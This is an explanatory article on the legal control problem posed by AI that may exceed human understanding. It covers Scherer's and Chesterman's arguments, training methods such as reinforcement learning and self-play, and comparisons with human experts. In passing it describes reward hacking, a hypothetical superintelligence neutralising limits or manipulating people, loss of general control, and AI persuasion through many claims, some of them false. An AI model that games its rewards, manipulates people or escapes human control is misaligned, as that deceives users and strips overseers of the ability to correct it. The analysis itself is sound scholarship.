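# AI beyond human understanding and the control problem for law

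## The claim and the legal problem it raises

The control problem is how to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system's conduct within limits that people set, when the system may be more capable than they are. For law, the problem is how to do this through statutes, licences, court judgments, fines and the officials who enforce them. Some legal scholars argue that AI strains these arrangements because AI systems can produce results that the people responsible for them did not foresee, cannot easily understand and may be unable to stop.

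A system's capability is what it can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone has tested for it. Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all fields of thought. A system that does so in a single field, such as chess, is superhuman in that field. Much of the legal writing concerns superintelligence, but the problem can arise with a system that is superhuman in only one narrow field.

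AI has no settled legal definition. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) settles for a definition he admits is circular, in which AI means machines that can perform tasks people would say required intelligence if a human performed them. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) replies that vagueness need not prevent regulation, since governments already regulate energy, medicine and transport without sharp definitions.

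### Four premises

Put as an argument, the claim has four premises.

1. AI systems can reach results that experts would not reach unaided.
2. People may be unable to follow those results in the time they have to act on them.
3. Legal tools rely on someone who can foresee what a system will do, understand what it has done, or compel a change in its conduct.
4. Those tools therefore weaken as the gap between the system's capability and people's own grows.

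The later sections examine each premise, starting with the evidence on how machines perform against specialists and how well people can check them, then the legal tools one at a time. A reader can accept some premises and reject others. For example, someone who agrees that machines outperform experts at certain tasks may still expect the experts to catch up soon enough, or expect other machines to help with the checking. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, grants that there are compelling reasons to question whether superintelligence is feasible, but that doubt doesn't settle what happens in individual fields.

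The word "or" in the third premise is important because losing one capacity disables only the legal tools that depend on it. A manufacturer can pay compensation for harm from a product it does not fully understand, and an inspector can close a factory without being able to predict its next accident. The fourth premise may therefore hold for one branch of law and fail for another.

The second premise also needs care, because people have long relied on things they could not explain. Aspirin dates from the late nineteenth century, but scientists could not say how it worked until late in the twentieth. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) uses this example to introduce the title term, which means relying on answers without explanations. He accepts that doing so brings benefits, but worries that the debt is compounding quickly in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs derive their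 rules from data.

### Prediction, verification, understanding and control

Arguments about whether people can keep up with AI often confuse prediction, verification, understanding and control. Prediction means saying beforehand what a system will do. Verification means establishing that a result is correct, which a person can do without understanding why. Understanding means knowing why a result is correct, and knowing it well enough to explain the result, use it elsewhere and notice when it fails. Control means being able to stop the system or change what it does.

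A person may be able to control, predict, verify or understand a machine's output without being able to do the other three. Suppose a car's satellite navigation directs it off the motorway one junction early. The driver, who is new to the area, has control because she can ignore the instruction, but she did not expect it and does not know whether the detour saves time or why it might. Her son in the back seat makes the trip every Friday and predicted the instruction, but he cannot control the car and has never found out whether the detour is quicker. A friend who sets off at the same moment by the usual road and compares arrival times afterwards can verify that the detour was quicker that day, without having expected it or learned the reason. A traffic engineer at home may understand why the detour works on Fridays, because he knows that a factory's change of shift blocks the next junction.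 But that knowledge does not enable him to predict what the device will recommend tonight, verify that this particular car arrived sooner or turn the car round.

Legal tools depend on these capacities to different degrees. Negligence, which is liability for harm a person causes by failing to take reasonable care, depends heavily on prediction because courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated the harm, a test called foreseeability. A regulator that certifies products before sale needs verification. A rule that a human must review a machine's decisions assumes that the reviewer can understand them to some degree, and an order to shut a system down works only to the extent that somebody can control it. If experts could check a result in an afternoon but needed a year to explain it, the human reviewer would have a much harder job than the certifying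 regulator.

### Law before and after harm

Lawyers also sort legal tools by when they operate. *Ex post* law responds after harm has occurred. The main example here is tort law, under which an injured person sues for compensation. Tort includes negligence and also strict liability, which requires defendants to pay however careful they were. Tort has some effect in advance too, because the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care. *Ex ante* law restricts an activity before harm occurs, through licences, safety standards, inspections or bans. Scherer thinks that the foreseeability and control problems might make *ex post* law completely ineffective, particularly where a system poses a catastrophic risk.

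Legislatures, regulators and courts share this work, and much of Scherer's article concerns which of them should do what about AI. Because voters elect legislators, Scherer would give legislatures the choices that depend on values, such as how much public risk to accept and whether there are areas, including military and police work, in which people should never cede decisions to machines. But legislators are generalists. They rely on lobbyists and hearings for technical knowledge, and only a few of them attend the hearings. They usually delegate the details to a regulator (an "agency" in American usage) and supervise it through its budget, hearings and the power to take the delegation back.

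Regulators can hire specialists, investigate on their own initiative and write rules before anyone suffers harm. Scherer acknowledges that these advantages shrink when a technology is new. The few people who understand it can command high salaries in industry, and specialists in today's AI may struggle to assess later systems. An American federal rule must also go through regulatory analysis, executive review and public comment, and by the time it takes effect, the product it covers may already have caused harm or become obsolete.

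A judge cannot decide how the law will treat a new kind of machine until someone brings a claim, which in tort generally requires an injury. Courts are good at establishing what happened in a particular case, and litigation can bring out detailed information about a product's design, but courts are poorly placed to judge a technology as a whole. The jury sees the injury but not the people who benefited from the technology, and it hears from experts whom the opposing parties chose. Scherer would therefore leave courts to allocate responsibility after harm occurs, under a scheme that offers limited liability to makers of AI systems that a regulator has certified.

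### Unexpected solutions

Scherer begins his case that AI is unusually hard to regulate by pointing out that it can surprise people. Chess programs play moves that contradict the basic precepts of human strategy. Following the statistician Nate Silver, he attributes these moves to the program's speed of calculation and its lack of a human player's fixed ideas about the right way to play, rather than to creativity. People short of time settle for a good enough option, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon named "satisficing". A computer can search many more possibilities in the same time, including some that a person would never consider or would reject early.

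His medical example is C-Path, a machine-learning program that analyses breast cancer tissue. Pathologists already suspected that studying the stroma, the supportive tissue around the cancerous cells, together with the cells might help them forecast the course of the disease. A large study with C-Path indicated that features of the stroma were a better guide than features of the cancer cells themselves, contrary to prevailing medical thought. *Emerging Tools for Computer-Aided Diagnosis and Prognostication*, an overview of such methods, reports that Beck and colleagues, who developed the program, applied it to thousands of descriptors of the tissue's form to predict five-year survival. It accurately separated patients with good and poor prospects, partly through features that traditional quantitative methods could not detect. At the time of that overview, nobody had explained the molecular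 basis of the pattern, and researchers had yet to establish that computer-aided interpretation worked on whole slides as well as on small tissue samples.

Both cases support the premise that machines can reach results that experts had missed, but they give much less support to the premise that people cannot follow such results. Pathologists could state C-Path's finding in a sentence and examine the stroma themselves. They did not know the biological reason for the finding, which makes it closer to aspirin, a drug doctors used before they knew how it worked, than to a result beyond human comprehension.

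These surprises are awkward for lawyers because developers want them. Customers value AI for finding what people overlook, so developers have a commercial reason to build systems that will act in unforeseen ways. They intend this to happen but cannot foresee the particular actions. Systems that continue to learn after sale add to the difficulty, because their behaviour depends partly on data their makers never saw. Scherer fears that courts might treat this later learning as a superseding cause, an intervening event that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability, which could leave victims with nobody to sue.

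The IEET commentary questions whether this gap is serious. Courts can already impose liability without fault and hold one party liable for another's acts, as they do with employers and their employees. Legislators or judges could extend either rule to AI. Scherer himself observes that courts have always adjusted their rules on causation as technology changed. The disagreement is partly about timing, because tort law develops slowly and a victim who sues early bears the risk of unsettled law.

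In 2016 Scherer also noted that the surprises had been limited in scope. A chess program that makes a strange move is still only playing chess. That limit is less reassuring now. Kolt describes AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools such as a browser, which carry out market research, build product prototypes and buy household goods. An unexpected step by such an agent can affect people who never chose to use it.

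### Losing control, locally or generally

Foresight and control can fail independently, and Scherer discusses them separately. He lists mostly ordinary causes of losing control, such as a corrupted file, damaged input equipment, a security breach, or flawed programming. Speed is another cause. Automated trading systems, for example, execute orders too quickly for anyone to intervene, and in the "flash crash" of 2010 the interaction between such systems had a very large economic effect in a very short time.

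He then distinguishes between losing local control and losing general control. A loss of local control occurs when the people legally responsible for operating and supervising a system can no longer control it. A loss of general control occurs when no human being can. If a hospital cannot stop a faulty scheduling program but the program's manufacturer can, the loss is only local, and a court or regulator can still order the manufacturer to stop it. After a general loss of control, nobody could carry out such an order.

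Scherer considers a general loss of control the far more dangerous kind, but not a disaster in itself. A system beyond anyone's control might pose no significant public risk if its objectives matched the public's. He doubts that developers could easily ensure this, because human values are hard to define precisely. He borrows an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on AI, in which programmers give a system the goal of minimising human suffering. Because people find ways to suffer even in paradise, the best available solution is to eliminate people. Greater intelligence would not correct the mistake, because the system would be pursuing exactly the goal its programmers gave it.

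The IEET commentary, which calls the general form "global", welcomes this framing because it puts less weight on intelligence. Systems with fairly modest abilities can do serious damage once they are outside human control, which complicates the fourth premise. Trading programs did not need to be smarter than traders to act faster than them, and some failures of legal control may have little to do with a gap in understanding.

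Scherer still saw a role for law. He pointed out that difficulty in controlling a finished system does not make its development any harder to regulate. Regulating development has its own problems, because people can build AI without conspicuous premises, from several countries at once, using components whose makers never knew what they would become part of. Outsiders may also be unable to inspect the result. But he expected large companies and governments, which regulators and courts know where to find, to lead the field because they have the money, staff and computing power.

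### What enforcement presupposes

Finding the developer helps only if someone can still govern the system. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) considers a superintelligence that nobody can govern, which it describes as still hypothetical. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues that licensing, liability and sanctions "presume enforceability" because they depend on the state's ability to compel obedience. Licences and penalties mean little if officials cannot stop unlicensed activity or if offenders can escape punishment. On his account, a superintelligence might predict and neutralise attempts to limit it, or manipulate people into compliance, so an emergency off switch is reassuring only while machines remain fallible.

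Chesterman divides the risks into control and alignment. Control concerns whether people could contain or deactivate a system whose capacities exceed their own. Alignment concerns whether the system's goals would remain consistent with human values. More broadly, it means the effort to make a system's aims and conduct match what its developers, users or society intend. Poor alignment may be tolerable while an operator can switch the system off. If nobody can, a well-aligned system may still do no harm, but people then depend entirely on its aims being right, and no court order could correct an error in them. Chesterman adds that misalignment can do grave damage well short of apocalypse. A system that puts efficiency a little ahead of dignity, or surveillance ahead of autonomy, could corrode democratic norms even if people were able to switch it off.

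The argument is conceptual, and Chesterman does not claim that any existing system could defy a state. Present law mostly avoids such a confrontation because courts and regulators compel people and companies, which have assets and directors, and leave each company to govern its own machines. Chesterman would keep this arrangement for now and treat AI systems as tools and property, although he sketches several options for legal personality (the ability to hold rights and duties in law). Kolt doubts that sanctions against the systems themselves would work reliably once they were more capable than humans.

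Enforcement against today's developers therefore requires that the state can compel the company and that the company can control the system. Scherer's expectation about large, visible firms concerns only the first requirement. The threat of a large fine may persuade a company to spend more on safety or keep a product off the market, but its engineers would still lack a method of controlling the system, because nobody has yet invented one.

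## How a machine can outperform people with years of training

A program that learns from people can still outperform the best of them and reach results that experts miss. To achieve this, developers can train a model on more text than anyone could read, reward it for answers that pass an automatic check, have it practise against itself, give it longer to work on each problem, and run as many copies of the trained system as their hardware allows. A single product may combine all of these methods.

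### Training on text

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. The result is a "base model" that can continue text on almost any subject.

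The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 370,000 years to read them all. No specialist has comparable breadth, and breadth alone may let a model connect a method in one field with a problem in another.

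Deep expertise is harder to learn from human writing, because the model learns to predict what people wrote, including their mistakes. DeepSeek's researchers argue that copying human reasoning limits a model's performance to the level of its examples. They add that written solutions often leave out the doubts and checks that helped people reach the answer, so a model trained on those solutions has little chance to learn these habits.

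### Rewarding answers that pass a check

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something and receives a score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program needs no example to copy. For language models, the score often comes from an automatic check of whether the final answer is right. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with such checks as the dominant way to refine reasoning models after their initial training.

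DeepSeek used the method alone to turn its base model into a system called R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 attempted solutions to each question. A simple rule compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones, and a computer ran coding solutions against test cases. The algorithm then scored each attempt relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread.

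Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, without anyone telling the model how to reason.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to re-examine its steps and try alternatives. It also began to mix English and Chinese within a single solution. When the developers later added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became easier to read but performance fell slightly. Checking the final answer doesn't make the reasoning intelligible, so a training method can make a system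 more capable but harder to understand.

The method works only as well as the check on the model's answers. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge mathematics and code, because a model in training tends to find shortcuts that earn high scores from such a judge without doing the task, a problem called reward hacking. No simple rule can grade an essay, so for general tasks the company used a neural network to score helpfulness, but only in the last 400 steps of training.

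When a question is so hard that all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every relative score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the questions a model would have to learn from to extend its abilities.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after such training, allowing many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with more attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its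 trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and found that most of those problems had at least one correct answer that followed from sound reasoning. They conclude that training makes a model more likely to use lines of reasoning it could already find occasionally, but also makes it lose some rare ones.

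Cai and colleagues think the boundary can move. They identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the solutions came from a teacher model, the experiment does not show that a model can move the boundary without help. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, calls the question open. Both experiments used models far smaller than DeepSeek's, which has 671 billion weights.

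The disagreement matters less to someone who relies on a system than to someone who has to assess it in advance. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt worked, while a trained model that solves it on the first attempt may well outperform a specialist. But an assessor who does only a few trial runs would probably miss an ability that appears once in 256 attempts, and later training could make it routine.

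### Self-play

In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed the method through a series of programs for the board game Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from both human games and self-play. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started with random weights and the rules of each game. Given a position, its network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then explores many continuations, concentrating on moves that look promising and that it has not yet explored much. Because the search looks ahead,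 it usually selects a better move than the network would alone.

After the game, an algorithm adjusts the network so that its guesses better match the search's choices and its estimates better match the actual result. The next search starts from better guesses and reaches better choices, which the network then learns. The network is never trained to match human players, so human skill does not limit how well it can play.

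AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won by choosing better which positions to examine, and it examined only about 80,000 a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. In 2016 Scherer attributed the strange moves of chess programs partly to speed of calculation, which explains AlphaZero's play poorly. AlphaZero also rediscovered the 12 openings most popular among human players, which is evidence that much of what people had worked out about the game was sound.

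Self-play of this kind requires exact rules, a perfect computer simulation of the activity, and a result nobody can dispute. The skill it produces is also narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

Language-model researchers have adapted self-play by replacing the two players with a "challenger" that sets problems and a "solver" that attempts them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) traces this work to AlphaZero. The challenger typically earns its reward for problems at the edge of the solver's ability, so the problems get harder as the solver improves. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trained a model this way without any curated problems, while comparable models used between 2,000 and 484,000. However, the model had already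 learned from a large body of human text before self-play began.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that such self-play works remarkably well where a program can check the answers, as in formal theorem proving. It also reports evidence that training collapses by default unless developers control which examples enter the training data and tie the reward to something real. If the challenger and solver share a mistaken idea of what makes a good answer, they can reinforce it in each other indefinitely.

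### Longer work on each problem

A developer can also improve results without changing the weights, by giving the model more computing time for each question. AlphaZero had a minute for each move in its match against Stockfish. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and a user can ask for many attempts and take the most common answer. This kind of voting raised R1-Zero's AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's.

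Extra computing time brings diminishing returns, however. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 ways of using it, in which the largest gain was 7.1 percentage points, at about 20 times the cost. They also cite evidence that without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. A long search may produce the right answer, but someone or something still has to recognise it. The model is also no better after the session unless its developers train it further on the result, as AlphaZero's did.

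### Copying and the 20,000-hour sum

Every copy of a trained model has the original's abilities, whereas a surgeon's ten years of training cannot be copied to someone else. Machine learning can also run in parallel. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games, and all the games trained one network. People can pool knowledge too, but more slowly, and *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) suggests why. Forecasters who worked in teams made better predictions than those who worked alone, but each had to read much of the same material, and they could share their findings only as fast as they could read and write.

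A person who studies 2,000 hours a year for ten years puts in 20,000 hours. A thousand copies of an AI system, each working at ten times human speed, would do 10,000 hours of human work every hour, so they would cover the same amount in two hours.

The two-hour figure assumes that the copies can divide the work perfectly, which they usually cannot. Some steps have to follow others, just as a student needs algebra before calculus. If a tenth of the 20,000 hours must happen in order, those 2,000 hours take a single copy 200 hours at ten times human speed. The total is then about 202 hours, or more than eight days, instead of two hours. Even a million copies would need more than 200 hours, because extra copies do not speed up the steps that must happen in order.

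If a thousand identical copies of a model read the same textbook, they learn about as much as one copy would, and they are likely to try similar approaches to a problem and make similar mistakes. Copies in use do not automatically share what each has learned. Someone has to collect that information and retrain the model or update a shared store of instructions, and either step can also spread errors.

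Experiments can limit how fast an AI makes progress. If a cell culture takes three weeks to grow, a thousand copies of the AI will still have to wait three weeks. Delay can be a problem even when all the work happens inside a computer. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each piece of work took so long to evaluate. Sotala thinks waiting would limit an AI less than critics think, because it could test its predictions against existing recordings, online discussions and scientific papers. He accepts that physics would probably require new experiments.

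Learning can still be very fast where none of these obstacles applies. AlphaZero trained at chess for four hours on 5,000 chips, or 20,000 chip-hours, though a chip-hour is not equivalent to an hour of human study. Sotala offers a more modest comparison, in which AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year in total, while Lee Sedol had played professionally since 1995, about twenty times as long.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

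In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a whole that far outperforms any existing organisation or system. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than other animals.

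Faster hardware leads towards the speed form, and copying leads towards the collective form if the copies can coordinate. Neither requires any copy to have an idea that a person could not follow. The clearest evidence of better quality of thought comes from self-play in board games, where AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions. The evidence on language models is mixed. If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Broad training on text may improve quality somewhat by combining more knowledge than any one person has.

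People could in principle follow the work of a very fast system, or of a thousand coordinated copies, by taking longer or hiring more staff, though a regulator with 30 days to decide may not have that option. If a system's reasoning were qualitatively better than a person's, extra time and staff might not be enough.

### Where the methods run out

All of these methods depend on feedback, and so does human expertise. According to Sotala, experts learn to recognise which features of a situation matter and to simulate what will follow from each possible action. They learn this through practice, but only if they find out promptly and clearly how well they did. He cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which lists weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the professions in which experts perform well, and clinical psychologists, stockbrokers, court judges and parole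 officers among those in which they perform poorly.

A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a parole officer who recommends keeping a prisoner in custody never learns what the prisoner would have done if released. A machine trained on the officers' past decisions could imitate them, but it would have no better evidence of who was right. The methods that enabled AlphaZero to surpass human players are therefore much less useful in many of the fields where legal decisions require judgement.

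Researchers are trying to extend these training methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) uses the language model itself as the checker, and *SCOPE* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended questions about documents and reports gains that carry over to other tasks. But Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable source of feedback, followed by tests that run a program, then learned judges, and last a model's own confidence. Researchers also tend to have demonstrated more improvement with the more reliable sources. Language models used as judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but they have biases, such as preferring longer answers.

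Data can also run short. If doctors have recorded only 200 cases of a rare disease, more computing power will not produce more cases. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) tests one possible way around this shortage. One model writes small computer programs, a second learns to predict their output, and the researchers measure whether this practice helps with natural data that neither model has seen. The work is an early proof of concept. Even if the method works on a large scale, it would teach general patterns, not facts that nobody has yet observed, such as the side effects of an untested drug.

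Some things are hard to predict, however intelligent the predictor. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argues that this limits how intelligent any system can usefully be.

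Sotala accepts the limit but sees no reason to think people are close to it. In a forecasting contest, the best amateurs in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the project's other forecasters predicted events 100 days ahead. By one estimate, people can handle about three causes at once in a mental simulation, while computer models can include thousands of variables. An AI also would not need to foresee everything, because it could respond to events as they happened, as a strong chess player does. Good play improves the odds in poker even though nobody can predict the next card.

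He concludes that an AI might acquire superhuman abilities within days or weeks, because he finds no practical minimum for the time required. But the lack of a known minimum does not make a rapid rise likely. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes an account of a workshop where some participants confidently expected AI to improve itself faster than society could adapt, while others expected progress slow enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge.

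## What comparisons with human experts show

AI systems have matched or beaten specialists at answering hard mathematics questions, arguing about policy in a text chat and forecasting news events. They have done badly at open-ended research, and in the one large laboratory trial they gave beginners little measurable help. These findings bear on the first premise, that machines can reach results experts would not reach unaided. How strongly they support it depends on who the human participants were, what tools they had and how long they could take.

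### Mathematics and medical diagnosis

FrontierMath is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the company's newest model.

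The last score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems. Earlier models may have lost marks for correct answers, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 5% to 98% in 14 months.

A model can also score highly from memory if its training data included the questions or answers, a problem researchers call contamination. This is a concern for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for it and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of those it had, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce.

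Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained that figure using a harness with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. With the foundation's standard harness, the same model scored 62.7% on the same day. AgentWiki reports a similar gap on FrontierMath Tier 4, where a Google system for coordinating mathematical work scored 48% and the Gemini model alone scored 19%. A regulator that tests only the bare model may therefore underestimate what a customer with better software can achieve with it.

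None of these scores can show that a machine has gone beyond human ability, because someone had to know the answers to mark them. A score of 98% means that the machine solved almost every problem in the set, all of which at least one mathematician had already solved. That may still be more than any single mathematician could manage across so many branches of the subject.

In medicine, the comparison with people is more direct but less fair. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or a program starts with a short summary and must ask for each further finding. A Microsoft system built on OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, while practising doctors averaged 20%. However, the doctors were generalists and worked without colleagues, textbooks or search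 engines. In practice, a family doctor would look things up and refer such a patient to a specialist, so the 20% figure is a poor measure of what the medical profession can do.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion more carefully and against stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without knowing which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the average shift with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

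The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They also included 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

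| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Group averages can hide a few exceptionally persuasive individuals, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The best of the 275 persuaders was still 4 points below the AI average.

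Forty-three of the debaters then had about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI kept a lead of 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Without these limits, the AI produced 294-word replies almost at once, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half over each reply. The limits also reduced the AI's factual claims to about 12 per conversation, from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. The AI's advantage therefore looks like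 a case of Bostrom's speed superintelligence in one narrow field, with little sign that its individual arguments were better than a debater's.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

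When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and a friend or a doorstep canvasser might compare better with the AI.

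### Forecasting

Forecasting questions avoid the problem of the known answer because nobody knows the outcome when forecasters make their predictions. On 5 September 2026, an AI system became the first to win a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions ranged from the price of crude oil to the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

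The cup covers only four months, and its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewards entrants whose forecasts stay the most accurate for the longest time, which suits a program that can answer every question on the first day.

Metaculus ran a stricter comparison between January and April 2026, in which ten professional forecasters and the leading AI systems answered the same 99 questions. The AI systems could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts on each side and scored the two teams against each other, with zero meaning equal accuracy. The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow win could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored −20.03. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system in 2026.

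The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026 it published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' results come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answering new questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The comparison needs a statistical adjustment to account for two years of different questions, and that adjustment becomes less reliable as the gap grows.

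These contests also leave out the forecasts legislators need most. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, from conditional ones, such as what a change in police funding would do to crime. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

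### Research and laboratory work

The evidence on the other side comes from work with no fixed list of questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and access to the internet and specialised chips. The scientists who wrote each paper then graded the agent's write-up.

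Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all of the engineering without human help. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nearly all of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. They also started with hypotheses much like the authors'. They failed mostly because of poor judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

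The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to change the design of the study. The reviewers that the agents relied on to assess their own work rejected every draft. Since both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether those reviewers were discerning or simply harsh, so the results do not establish that AI is better at judging research than at doing it.

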